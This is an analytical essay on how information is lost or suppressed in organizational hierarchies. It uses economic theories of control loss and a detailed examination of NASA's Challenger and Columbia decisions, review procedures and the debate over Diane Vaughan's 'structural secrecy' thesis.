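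In a flatter hierarchy, information passes through fewer managers, but each manager has more people to listen to. A firm with 100 workers needs three levels, counting the workers, if each manager supervises ten people, and four if each supervises five. Managers with five subordinates can listen to each one more carefully, but what they learn has to pass through one more person to reach the top. Which arrangement loses less information depends on whether managers lose more by being overstretched or by passing messages on.

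Williamson's α is about control, while the probability of 0.8 in the caveat example is about reports. He connects control to reports by arguing that the head of a firm gives worse instructions when he gets worse information and has more people to instruct. He held that control loss would occur even if subordinates shared their superiors' goals perfectly, and would be greater if they did not. That makes his theory closely related to structural secrecy. He assumed a value for α and did not measure it in a firm.

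Not everyone accepted that losses must limit a firm's size. Marris and Mueller offered a model in 1980 in which each message equals b times the previous one plus a random error, and good monitoring can keep b below one. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject it, arguing that a copy can't be more faithful than the original. That is true, and close to the data processing inequality, but the model seems consistent with it. If b is below one, old errors fade at each level instead of piling up, but so does the original message. With b at 0.8, the original message's weight after four levels is 0.8⁴, the same 0.41 as before.

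Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that the loss depends on how managers supervise, and that the number of levels doesn't limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is checking their work. Surprise checks may well stop people from shirking, but they would probably do less to prevent honest omissions, since the senders in the forecast experiments were already trying to be accurate.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson, using a simulation to argue that every organization, hierarchical or not, eventually becomes uncontrollable, even if nothing around it changes. By this they mean that its head no longer has the information needed to diagnose what is going wrong. When information is lost, the loss itself can also go unnoticed. But a simulation can only work out the consequences of its assumptions, and no surviving organization can disprove a prediction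 that control will fail "ultimately".

### Ambition and insecurity

In Williamson's model, even a perfectly loyal staff loses information. The economists Gordon Tullock and Anthony Downs, writing about government bureaucracy in the 1960s, paid more attention to subordinates' self-interest. According to Econlib's *Inside Leviathan*, Tullock argued that a government office has no profits or losses to judge its staff by. Supervisors therefore promote people for things like flattery, seniority and popularity, and employees have good reason to do what their supervisors wish.

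*Inside Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1967) set out a general theory of decision-making in which officials rationally pursue their own goals. An official's chances of promotion and better pay depend on superiors, according to the student notes in Wikisum's *Downs*. Downs used the term "authority leakage" for the way orders lose force as they pass down the chain. Econlib calls the corresponding loss on the way up "information leakage".

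Forgetful people may drop good news as well as bad, but careerists, who want to please their superiors, are likely to soften mostly the bad. The total distortion can be large even if no one tells a big lie. If a project is heading for a cost overrun of $100 million and each of four levels trims the estimate by 10%, top management hears of about $66 million. A director who suspects this can add something back to every estimate, but will then exaggerate the overruns that honest subordinates report.

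A 1973 study of real subordinates by Athanassiades linked the distortion of upward communication to ambition and insecurity, and treated it as a way for subordinates to pursue their own needs. An ambitious person may distort a report to look good, while an insecure one may do so to avoid trouble. These motives call for different remedies, since making jobs more secure might reassure the insecure person but would not remove the ambitious one's reason to impress.

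Superiors also contribute to the loss of knowledge. *Critical upward feedback in organisations* used a survey of 146 staff at a health care organization, 15 interviews and six focus groups to study whether staff responded critically or positively to senior managers' decisions. People tend to be especially sensitive to criticism, so a manager may discourage it with a cool response without meaning to. Bisel, Messersmith and Kelley (2012), in *Supervisor-Subordinate Communication*, call the result the "hierarchical mum effect". Subordinates are reluctant to disagree with a supervisor, so they stay silent or say something vague, and the organization fails to learn. Their paper offers nine propositions about how this works but doesn't test them.

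This is the first serious difficulty for a purely structural account of lost knowledge. People in a hierarchy have too much to read and must keep their reports short, but they also have a motive to please the bosses who can promote or dismiss them. That motive comes from the way the organization distributes rewards, so one could call it structural too. But if structural secrecy includes a manager toning down a warning to get promoted, it is no longer an alternative to deliberate concealment.

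It is fairly clear that information can be lost without any motive, because the senders in the forecast experiments had none and still lost so much of it. It is much harder to say how much of the loss inside a real organization comes from motives. A link between insecurity and distortion doesn't show which causes which, and insecure employees may work in troubled departments with more bad news to report. The usual definition of distortion also doesn't separate motivated changes from unmotivated ones. Fulk, Mani and McLaughlin define it as modifying messages on their way to a receiver, which covers honest condensing as well as flattery.

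Whether reports lose good news or bad news can help identify the cause. In the experiments of Graeber and colleagues, reliable forecasts came to seem less reliable and unreliable ones more reliable, by similar amounts. If an organization's reports lose bad news but keep good news, forgetting of that kind can't be the whole explanation. Ambition or fear might explain the difference, but so might a procedure like NASA's, in which every component had to be classified as an "Acceptable Risk" before the shuttle could fly.

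A more direct test would add a required line for doubts to every report. People who had failed to think of their doubts would probably fill it in, as the senders did when they saw a reminder, but people worried about their careers might still write "none".

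## Why did NASA's own reviews not stop the flights?

Besides using written reports, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review before every launch, in which people who had not worked on a component questioned those who had. Vaughan describes the review as designed to protect against structural secrecy, which makes it a hard test of her theory. Reviewers asked about the O-rings over several years and still approved the flights, so a negligent failure to ask does not explain the accident.

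### Who presented and who challenged

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described a review that moved up through four levels before each launch. The Associate Administrator for Space Flight, at NASA headquarters, began it by setting the dates. At Level IV, the contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready to fly, as Thiokol did for the boosters. At Level III, NASA's project managers reviewed that certification, and at Marshall the center's director then also heard a presentation. At Level II, each project vouched for its hardware to the shuttle program manager at Johnson Space Center in Houston. At Level I, about two weeks before launch, the Associate Administrator chaired a conference with NASA's chief engineer, the program manager, the center directors, the project managers and senior people from the contractors. Another meeting, a day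 before launch, dealt with unfinished business and new problems.

Some levels held more than one review. The booster motors for Challenger's last flight went through eight reviews, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986). Vaughan writes that people from outside the work group, whose only job was to find flaws, aggressively challenged its risk assessments. Before 1986, however, engineers attended only the lower-level reviews, and at the top reviews managers defended analyses others had done.

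If each of eight reviews independently has an even chance of catching an arithmetic mistake, only one such mistake in 256 gets past them all. But extra reviews hardly help against an assumption that everyone shares or a test that nobody ran, just as extra reporting chains don't help if they all lose the same caveats.

### What the presenters left out

In what NASA called a "delta review", managers reported only what hardware had performed outside expectations on the previous flight. They had to explain the problem and say what they had done about it. This kept the meetings manageable, but expectations could change. Once Thiokol and Marshall had declared some O-ring erosion acceptable, they could present later erosion as no worse than before.

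A review run this way can raise fewer alarms over time even if the hardware gets no safer. Suppose that damage varies at random from flight to flight, and that managers must explain only damage worse than any before it. After n flights, the next one has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the worst so far, because each of the n + 1 flights is equally likely to be the worst. On average, the first eight flights would set about 2.7 records, including the one the first flight always sets. The next sixteen would set only about one more. The people in the review might well mistake the falling number of alarms for progress.

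The House committee found that O-ring damage had occurred more than 25 times by the time of the accident, and that the rate had risen steadily since 1983. Nobody would notice that trend by comparing each case with the worst one so far.

Timing made things worse for Challenger's last flight, because the previous shuttle mission did not fly until halfway through the review, and for much of it there was no recent flight to report on. The two inquiries give different accounts of what the top level heard. The commission found no mention of the O-rings in "several inches of paper" from the reviews. The House committee wrote that the Associate Administrator, Jesse Moore, did hear of new erosion at the final review. A Thiokol manager said that Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, described it there as "within the experience base". The two accounts would be consistent if the erosion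 was mentioned aloud but nobody wrote it down.

Moore also didn't know that the boosters were under a "launch constraint". Marshall had imposed it in July 1985, after hot gas damaged a backup O-ring, and Mulloy had then waived it for six flights in a row. The commission treated this as a serious failure to inform the people above him. The House committee thought it had probably made little difference, because those people already knew about the erosion. At Marshall, a launch constraint required someone to address the problem at the next review, but it didn't stop the shuttle from flying.

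### Reviewers without an analysis of their own

The shuttle had 60 million parts, and NASA did not generally estimate which were most likely to fail, even among the 700 or so with the same classification as the boosters. NASA argued that engineers redesigned a part after finding a weakness in it, so the earlier data no longer applied. The House committee replied that without such estimates it was unclear how NASA could concentrate on the most dangerous parts. The committee also found that a proposal to move a strip of Velcro got the same level of scrutiny as a change to an engine pump.

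Reviewers therefore depended on the work groups to tell them what mattered. This information dependence limited what their challenges could achieve. A reviewer could point out that two charts disagreed or that a conclusion went beyond the data. But if the charts agreed and the data seemed sufficient, the reviewer would have needed other tests or calculations to show that the joint was unsafe, and the work group did the engineering. The booster group answered each challenge with more numbers, and in Vaughan's account this gradually persuaded administrators and safety officials that the design was an acceptable risk.

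The House committee took a similar view of what such reviews can do. It wrote that they "are not intended to replace engineering analysis", so they could not be expected to stop a flight over a flaw that "management had already determined represented an acceptable risk". It found the review procedure exceptionally thorough. It thought the underlying problem was years of poor technical decisions by top people at NASA and its contractors, whereas the presidential commission had put more weight on poor communication.

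Vaughan quotes this passage to support her theory, but in her version "Project management" had accepted the risk, and she explains in brackets that this means the booster work group. The House committee wrote only "management", and added that all levels of NASA management had known about the erosion. Vaughan's wording places the decision near the bottom of the hierarchy, while the committee's also includes top management.

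Headquarters had also seen some of the evidence. On August 19, 1985, Thiokol briefed officials there in detail on the O-rings and concluded that it was safe to keep flying as long as the joints met certain conditions, such as passing a leak check. Moore's deputy agreed and told Moore that the situation was acceptable. Moore later testified that he would have grounded the fleet if he had known then what he knew after the accident. The House committee believed him, but judged that the briefing contained enough to call for immediate action.

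Information dependence explains Moore's position fairly well, since he received a conclusion secondhand. It is less convincing as an explanation for the people with propulsion experience who attended the briefing. They had the data and could have disagreed with Thiokol's conclusion without running new tests.

### The safety offices and the outside panel

NASA's internal safety offices were poorly placed to do the separate analysis that the reviewers lacked. They got their money and authority from the organization they were supposed to check, and according to Vaughan they had no means of running their own tests. By 1986 NASA had about 500 professionals working on safety, reliability and quality, 71% fewer than in 1970. The agency as a whole had shrunk by 39%, from about 36,000 people to 22,000. NASA explained that it had ended some in-house programs and transferred some of the work. Contractors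 did much of the inspection, and some had enlarged their quality staffs, but their inspectors worked for the companies whose products they inspected.

NASA also told Congress that its inspectors had not missed any checkpoint that might have contributed to the accident. The House committee disagreed. A quality representative at Thiokol had signed off on tests of how temperature affected the O-rings, although nobody had performed them. Whether the sign-off was an honest mistake or a false entry, anyone higher up who relied on the form would have believed that the joint had passed.

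The external safety panel was independent of NASA's programs, unlike the internal offices, but it inspected infrequently and was not as close to the work. Vaughan adds that safety personnel heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers considered it serious, which for years they did not. Adding more outside reviewers might not have been enough. The House committee noted that panels of experts from the manufacturer, NASA and independent groups had all reviewed the booster motors, and that the gaps in testing had persisted anyway.

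### Columbia

Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost a second shuttle. About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch in January 2003, a large piece of foam insulation broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing at about 500 miles per hour. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere 16 days later, hot gas entered the damaged wing and Columbia broke up over Texas, killing its crew of seven.

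*NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) reports that foam had struck the shuttle on every mission. NASA had expected some damage to the heat-resistant tiles before the flights began, and had classed it as a maintenance problem. The Flight Readiness Review then approved flying with foam strikes, as it had once approved flying with eroded O-rings. At a press conference shortly after the accident, the shuttle program manager held up a piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it."

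The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the organizational causes deserved as much weight as the physical one. It listed tight budgets, schedule pressure, reliance on past success and barriers to disagreement, and it described a weakened safety system in terms close to Vaughan's. This appears to support the theory strongly, since the same failure had recurred in the same agency with different hardware.

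But the board's findings are not a fully independent confirmation of Vaughan's analysis. She testified at the board's hearings, joined its staff as a researcher and wrote a chapter of its report. The chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, had read her book within two weeks of the accident and recommended its concepts to other board members. Those concepts were already in the draft chapters when she joined the staff.

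The board went beyond what Vaughan told it. In April 2003, she knew of no evidence that schedule pressure had directly affected decisions about Columbia, but the board later presented such evidence. Some of its staff also argued for explanations based on individual leadership. The researchers compared the foam with other technical problems from the same period, for which NASA had halted launches until it fixed them. Because the organization was the same in both cases, the comparison suggests that NASA's structure did not keep every danger hidden, and that ambiguous problems like foam were the most likely to get past its reviews.

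### Was the refused request structural?

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for high-resolution pictures from military satellites to judge the damage to the wing. NASA's managers turned them down. The managers had decided, without adequate data, that the strike would only require repairs after landing.

Structural secrecy explains the long acceptance of foam better than it explains the decision not to get a picture of the wing during the flight. In the years before the flight, the people in charge had no separate assessment of the danger because nobody had made one. During the flight, some engineers knew what information they lacked and how they might get it. A picture would have provided new evidence from outside the usual reports, but the managers used their authority to refuse it.

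Vaughan counts differences in power as part of NASA's structure, and that structure helps explain why managers refused the engineers' request for pictures. The managers worked in an agency that had long treated foam damage as routine. At the hearings, board member Sheila Widnall suggested that NASA had gone from requiring proof that a flight was safe to requiring proof that it was not. If so, the engineers needed evidence of danger to get the pictures that might have provided it.

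However, a manager who refuses a request makes a choice, unlike an overloaded manager who never hears of it. Counting every use of rank as structure would blur the line between structural secrecy and suppression, as would counting careerism. It seems better to call the refusal a use of power that NASA's structure made easy and made look reasonable.

Whether the managers' decision was worse than a bad judgment depends on what they believed. If they honestly thought the damage was harmless, they made a mistake. If they suspected it was serious and preferred not to know, they were practicing strategic ignorance, which means avoiding knowledge in order to act or to deny knowing later. They decided without adequate data, which fits either possibility. The board also found that an informal chain of command had made decisions outside NASA's rules. Vaughan names this as the one organizational cause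 of the Columbia accident that was absent from Challenger. Her argument that managers did not commit misconduct in 1986 relied heavily on their having followed the rules, so it does not easily apply to Columbia.

### The reforms after 1986

NASA made many changes after Challenger. The managers responsible for the flawed decisions were transferred or retired early. NASA reviewed its list of critical parts, recorded the shuttle's technical problems to track them over time, and opened every level of the Flight Readiness Review to engineers. Astronauts took part in the final review and signed the authorization to launch. The House committee had told NASA to respond to each of its recommendations by February 15, 1987. Later that month, NASA's administrator and five other senior officials appeared at the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's hearing, *NASA's Response to the Committee's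 Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1987).

The changes that mattered most for structural secrecy did not go as planned. The table is based on Vaughan's account, which draws on the Columbia board's findings.

| Aim in 1986 | What NASA did | What happened by 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| A safety office with its own money and direct authority over all safety staff | Created the office, but left each center's safety staff under the center's director | The centers' safety offices still got their money from the activities they oversaw |
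| A flight rate that NASA could afford | Promised to put safety before schedule | Budgets fell, and the International Space Station brought new deadlines |
| Clearer reporting to headquarters | Moved control of the shuttle program from Houston to headquarters | The organization became more complex, and lines of communication were unclear again |
| Better tracking of recurring problems | Set up data systems and analyzed trends | The analyses deteriorated as staff left and contractors took over safety work |

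NASA never carried out the first of these reforms as the presidential commission had recommended. It carried out others, but they did not last. It hired more safety staff after the accident, then cut them when money became short. Vaughan puts much of the responsibility on the White House and Congress, which set NASA's budgets and approved its goals. Each safe return also made it easier to believe that the shuttle needed less checking. The number of reforms was itself reassuring, and many people at NASA thought the agency had changed so much that the Columbia accident could have nothing in common with the Challenger accident.

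Before the second accident, different managers accepted a different hazard in much the same way, which counts against the idea that NASA had merely had the wrong people in charge. The accident also suggests that better communication was not enough, since engineers could now attend every level of the review and the reviewers still approved flying with foam strikes. This fits the House committee's conclusion that the main failure was in technical judgment.

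But the Columbia accident can't show whether an independent safety office would have prevented it, because NASA didn't have the kind the commission wanted. It also can't separate the effects of structure from those of money, since someone who blamed only budget cuts and deadlines would have predicted much the same thing. Vaughan also acknowledges that people who look back after an accident tend to overlook the mistakes that earlier reforms prevented.

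The theory would be impossible to refute if every failed reform were taken to show that the structure had not changed enough. A fairer test would be to create an office with its own money and engineers, let it run its own tests, and see whether it overturned risk assessments that the ordinary reviews had approved. The Columbia board recommended something close to this, a technical authority funded by headquarters with no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA hurried to design a new safety center before the board had published the details, then discovered that the center was not the independent authority the board wanted. The board's version was controversial inside NASA, partly because it conflicted with ideas there about who should be accountable for what. NASA was still working on it when Vaughan wrote her 2005 chapter.

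## What happened the night before the Challenger launch?

NASA had already approved Challenger's last flight in its regular reviews when the weather changed. On January 27, 1986, high winds forced NASA to postpone the launch until the next morning, and forecasters expected the temperature to fall to about 18°F overnight. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching in such cold, but by midnight the company had reversed that advice.

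Vaughan thinks the structure that had hidden the danger for years also shaped the decision that night. A rival explanation is that Thiokol's executives understood their engineers well enough and overruled them to please their largest customer. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reached roughly that conclusion, as did the philosopher Daniel Little in *O-rings and production pressure*, a blog post that compares Vaughan's book with the 2009 memoir of Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site.

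### The first calls

NASA raised the subject of the cold first, when a manager at Marshall asked a Thiokol colleague at about 1 p.m. Eastern time whether it worried the company. The question reached Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager in Utah, who called Boisjoly and other engineers together. They agreed that the forecast temperature was far below any they had experience with. Ebeling phoned McDonald in Florida, who asked for a presentation with a recommended minimum temperature. McDonald also said that this should be an engineering decision, not a management one.

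On a first conference call at 5:45 p.m., the phone lines hissed and some of the right people were missing, according to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of Dunar and Waring's history of Marshall. Two Marshall managers came away with different ideas of what Thiokol wanted. Judson Lovingood, in Alabama, thought the company was recommending a delay, while his boss Stanley Reinartz, in Florida, thought it was only raising questions.

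Bad phone lines can explain Reinartz's first impression, which looks like the kind of honest misunderstanding Vaughan describes, but they can't explain his decision after Lovingood corrected him. Lovingood phoned Reinartz and told him that they should not launch if Thiokol persisted. He also suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle program from Houston. Reinartz testified that he himself decided not to take the matter to Aldrich's level.

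### The advice not to launch

The main call began at 8:45 p.m. The commission listed 34 participants: 14 at Thiokol's plant in Utah, 15 at Marshall in Alabama and five in Florida. They had only a telephone line and about a dozen faxed charts, some handwritten.

Thiokol argued that the O-rings might seal too slowly in the cold. When a booster ignites, the pressure bends its joints slightly open, and the first O-ring has to move into the gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is stiff, and Boisjoly compared sealing the gap with it to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the first ring moved too slowly, hot gas could get past it, and by then the joint might have opened too far for the second ring to seal.

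The engineers' best evidence came from a launch in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F, the coldest so far. Afterward the engineers found jet-black soot between the two rings, which meant that gas had passed the first one. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, presented the conclusion that NASA should not launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F.

Gas had also passed the first ring on a flight at 75°F, which weakened the argument about the cold. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had left more and blacker soot. When someone asked him to put a number on his concern, he said he couldn't, but that he knew the cold was "away from goodness".

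Vaughan blames some of the weakness in the engineers' argument on haste. The engineers wanted a decision before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin. They divided the charts among themselves and faxed them without reviewing them together, and NASA's managers found errors that contradicted the argument. Little gives the engineers more credit for how well they understood the joint. Both judgments can be right, because the engineers had a good physical explanation of the danger but a poor statistical case for it.

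### Marshall's challenge

Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, rejected the reasoning. He objected that the eve of a launch was a bad time to invent a new temperature rule, and asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the reasoning but would not recommend launching against the contractor's advice.

Mulloy later testified that he had been testing the logic of a recommendation, as he always did. Some others at Marshall also thought the exchange was ordinary. To Thiokol's people, the usual roles had been reversed, because they had to show that their hardware was unsafe to fly, when a contractor normally had to show that it was safe. Lund testified that he noticed the reversal only days later. Brian Russell, a Thiokol program manager who was on the call, says in Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger*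 (2026) that nobody could have met that standard, because it meant showing that the O-rings would fail.

A note from the time supports Thiokol's account of the reversal, which is useful because people may remember the call in a way that suits them. A Marshall materials engineer wrote down the question of whether anyone had ever expected to see Marshall want to fly when Thiokol didn't. The note doesn't show that Mulloy meant to bully anyone. Vaughan thinks NASA's managers were making their usual demand for hard numbers, though more harshly than usual because the schedule mattered so much. Even if such a demand is sincere, it can put pressure on a company that depends on the person making it.

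It is not certain who heard the remark about April. Mulloy didn't believe it had gone out over the line, and if it hadn't, it could not have swayed anyone in Utah. But Ebeling, who was in Utah, quoted it to a reporter three weeks after the accident.

### Half an hour on mute

Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for boosters, asked for five minutes to confer privately, and the group in Utah muted its line. The break lasted about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive in the room, began by saying that they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, another engineer, objected again. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the executives, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he saw that he was not persuading them.

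Mason testified that someone also told the executives that O-rings had still sealed in tests after engineers cut an eighth of an inch out of them, a result that had not come across clearly earlier. The four vice presidents then decided among themselves. When Lund hesitated, Mason told him to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat", and Lund agreed to the launch.

Structural secrecy explains very little of this half hour. The executives were in the same room as the engineers and saw the photographs, and Lund had presented the original advice himself. They may have misjudged the danger, but they heard the objection directly, not from a distance or through summaries.

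In the rival reading, Thiokol had a financial motive. According to Michigan Public, its contract was worth $800 million, was up for renewal that year, and imposed a $10 million penalty for a launch delay caused by the boosters. Dunar and Waring add that the commission overlooked NASA's December 1985 announcement of rules for bringing in a second supplier, which threatened Thiokol's monopoly. The contract also offered bonuses of up to 14% of its value for cost savings and prompt delivery, but no more than 1% for safety.

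However, a lost shuttle would have cost Thiokol a large penalty, so the money was also a reason for caution. No executive admitted to thinking about the contract. Mason said Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him, and that without data on the effect of cold, the decision came down to judgment.

The commission nevertheless concluded that Thiokol had changed its position "in order to accommodate a major customer". This is a reasonable inference, since the company withdrew its advice after the customer objected strongly, without any new flight data. Lund came close to confirming it when he testified that Marshall's reaction had led him to look for proof that the motor would fail.

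That still falls short of amoral calculation. In a passage Little quotes, Vaughan points out that even McDonald and Boisjoly did not accuse anyone of knowingly risking lives to stay on schedule. An executive who wants to keep a customer happy may give the customer's technical arguments too much weight and sincerely believe the launch is safe.

It is uncertain whether all the engineers opposed the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favor of launching, before or during the break. But he remembered that only he and Thompson kept arguing hard, and said that some colleagues had since expressed support for the decision. About ten engineers were in the room, and the others may have stayed silent because they agreed with Boisjoly, had doubts or were resigned.

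### What the other sites did not know

The call resumed at about 11 p.m. Kilminster read the new recommendation from a notepad. He said that the evidence about temperature was inconclusive, that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second ring would act as a backup. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Vaughan's explanation fits best here. The people in Alabama and Florida had not heard Boisjoly and Thompson protest. According to Dunar and Waring, nobody from Marshall knew that Mason was in the room. The engineers in Utah did not know that people at the other sites expected Thiokol to stop the launch. Hardy had said he would not go against the contractor, so a single sentence from Utah might have been enough to stop it. Russell told Michigan Public that his greatest regret is not saying there was a dissenting view. Boisjoly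 thought he had had his say and the decision then belonged to management.

Some engineers at Marshall also had doubts that they did not voice on the call. Ben Powers, a motor engineer, told his boss that he supported the contractor completely and that it was too cold to launch. His boss did not tell Hardy, who was asking his advisers not to let him make a "dumb mistake". Powers did not speak up himself, and said later that "you don't override your chain of command". Another engineer, Keith Coates, had raised concerns before the call but kept quiet during it because the boosters were no longer his responsibility.

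Vaughan attributes this kind of silence to the organization's norms about rank and expertise. It was also self-censorship, since people kept a relevant concern to themselves out of deference or because they believed it was not their place to speak. A video link would not have helped Powers, because he was at the same site as Hardy.

McDonald's testimony is a bigger problem for Vaughan's account. She writes that no one at the other two sites knew that Thiokol's engineers still objected. But McDonald, an engineer himself, was in Florida with Mulloy and Reinartz, and he testified that he argued with them for a delay both during the break and after the call. He told them he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why they had launched outside the temperatures the motor was qualified for.

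Mulloy remembered a milder conversation after the call, in which McDonald said that if the cold was not a good enough reason to wait, there were also the ice on the launch pad and the rough seas where ships were to recover the boosters. Even by his account, Mulloy and Reinartz knew that Thiokol's senior man on the spot wanted to wait, though not how hard his colleagues in Utah had argued against launching.

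In his one comment on the open line, just before the break, McDonald pointed out that a routine leak test pushed the first ring out of position and the second ring into position. He later said he had meant this as a warning about the first ring, but most listeners, including his own bosses, took it as reassurance about the second.

### The officials who were never told

At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich. They discussed the ice and the recovery ships, which might arrive too late to save the boosters' parachutes, but did not mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone had settled it. Lucas also learned that some people at Thiokol had at first advised against launching below 53°F. He did not tell Aldrich, because that was "not the reporting channel". Moore at NASA headquarters and Aldrich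 both testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, as did the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center.

In Vaughan's reading, the managers followed the rules. Since 1983, Marshall had not been required to report most problems with hardware that it alone was responsible for. Mulloy thought the O-ring dispute belonged at his own level and that he and his colleagues had resolved it. Aldrich agreed that Marshall had not violated any formal documentation, though he wished someone had told him.

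Some evidence counts against this. The 1983 change did not cover the most critical parts, which included the O-rings. The House Committee on Science and Technology found that Reinartz "may have violated" NASA's policy on launch reviews by not reporting the conference to Moore. Cecil Houston, who represented Marshall at the launch site, said that managers had always reported such disputes before. He blamed rivalry between Marshall and the space center in Houston where Aldrich worked.

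Whether the rules required a report depended on whether the dispute was really over, and the managers who would have had to report it were the ones who decided it was. The structure explains why silence was possible and seemed normal, but Reinartz and Mulloy still chose to stay silent. The rules may have allowed that but did not require it, and hours earlier Lovingood had suggested telling Aldrich.

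It is hard to say whether a report would have stopped the launch. The launch director and Lucas both said that fuller knowledge would have changed their position, but they said so after seven people had died. The House committee doubted that it would have changed the decision.

Aldrich's response to the ice on the launch pad gives some idea of how he might have reacted to Thiokol's recommendation. That morning Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told him that it could not assure NASA that launching was safe, because nobody knew where the ice would go. Aldrich took this as a small added risk rather than an objection. NASA's own engineers thought the ice would do no serious damage, and he went ahead. But Rockwell had been vaguer than Thiokol, whose written recommendation gave a specific temperature and might have been harder to dismiss.

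The ice crew also used an infrared instrument to measure about 8°F near the lower end of the right-hand booster, close to the joint that later failed. The reading would have interested everyone on the conference call, but the crew did not report it because no launch rule mentioned surface temperatures. This is a clear example of structural secrecy, since nobody had any reason to hide the reading and the procedure didn't prompt anyone to pass it on.

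### The chart that nobody drew

During the conference, people compared the temperatures of the seven flights on which O-rings had suffered damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F. Four of the flights were fairly cold and three were warm, so temperature seemed to make little difference.

The engineers had left out the flights without damage. After the accident, two members of the commission's staff, neither of them an engineer, compared temperature and damage for every launch, and the commission reported the result.

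| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

All four of the cold flights had damage, compared with only 15% of the warm ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been

(7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21) ≈ 0.003

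or about one in 300. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because whoever divides flights into cold and warm after seeing the results can choose the most striking place to do it. The table also can't show how likely a joint was to fail completely at 29°F, the temperature that NASA expected at launch. But 29°F was 24 degrees below the coldest flight so far, and there was no longer any good reason to think that cold was harmless.

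Vaughan believes that this chart would have stopped the launch, which is plausible because Marshall was asking for numbers. The missing chart is also good evidence of an honest mistake, because the engineers who most wanted a delay had every reason to draw it. But it isn't structural secrecy in the strict sense. Thiokol and Marshall both had the records, and nobody had made a finding that the structure could keep from others.

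After the cold flight of January 1985, a briefing for one of Marshall's reviews noted that low temperature made it more likely that gas would pass the first ring. The 18-page briefing had been cut to a single page by the time it reached NASA's top review. That page did not mention temperature, though the omission may have been innocent.

That summer, Thiokol tested how well O-rings sprang back to keep contact with metal as a gap opened. At 75°F, a ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. Thiokol sent Marshall the results on August 9, ten days before the briefing at NASA headquarters. Dunar and Waring write that Marshall had evidently told Thiokol to omit from the briefing a sentence saying cold made the sealing problem worse.

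Marshall's managers had seen erosion after both warm and cool flights, so they did not believe that temperature was a factor. They may have thought they were removing a mistake. But deliberately removing a specific warning is closer to suppression than shortening a briefing is, and it kept headquarters from judging the point for itself.

### How many engineers expected a disaster?

Vaughan writes that all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the conference expecting more damage to the boosters but not a catastrophe. The one who feared a catastrophe said nothing on the call. Michigan Public reports instead that Ebeling and a few others expected an explosion at ignition. Ebeling's daughter, who also worked at Thiokol, remembers him beating the dashboard on the drive to work and saying that everyone was going to die.

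Vaughan's figure of one engineer is probably too low. She worked from interviews and thousands of pages of records from the time, while Ebeling's daughter was describing a morning 40 years earlier whose outcome she knew. People who have lived through a disaster can easily come to remember having been sure it would happen. But Ebeling was already alarmed before the accident. In 1986 he told the commission that he had wanted Thiokol to stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals.

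For judging the executives, the number matters less than what the engineers told them, which was all they could respond to. Russell says he and his colleagues were warning of a significant increase in risk. An executive could hear that warning, underestimate it and approve the launch without believing he was sending the crew to their deaths.

### Following the rules in good faith

Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds most of Vaughan's book persuasive but objects that her case for there having been no misconduct relies too heavily on people at NASA having followed the rules. He writes that her argument "tends to assume what needs to be proven". He sees no clear evidence that anyone at NASA used the rules as cover for misconduct, but he argues that their compliance can't rule it out.

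The objection seems right, and it applies most directly to the call to Aldrich, where Mulloy's behavior would have looked the same whether or not he was hiding the dispute. If he believed the dispute was over, he could follow the reporting rules and honestly judge that he didn't need to mention it. If he suspected that Aldrich would delay the launch, the same rules gave him an excuse not to mention it.

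Meiksins also notes that Vaughan seems to have had limited access to events inside Thiokol. The engineers may have been more worried before January 1986 than she could tell from the records she saw. He points out that they made an extremely unusual recommendation as soon as NASA asked, without hard evidence. Thiokol apparently said nothing until then. A contractor may not feel free to volunteer doubts about its product to the agency that buys it.

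Thiokol's internal papers give this some support. In October 1985 Ebeling began a report with "HELP!" because other departments were holding up work on the seals. According to Dunar and Waring, nobody at Marshall saw the memos in which Thiokol's engineers complained. When a member of the commission asked Ebeling whether he had voiced his view that shipments should stop, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." It is unclear whether he was afraid to go further or had no channel for doing so. Either way, the engineers would appear calmer in Marshall's files than they were.

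### What the managers said afterward

In their first testimony, the managers left out the argument. At a public hearing on February 6, Lovingood told the commission that Thiokol had recommended launching. He mentioned some concern about the cold, but not that the company had first advised against the launch. Four days later, in a closed session, Mulloy said everyone had concluded that the temperatures were not a problem.

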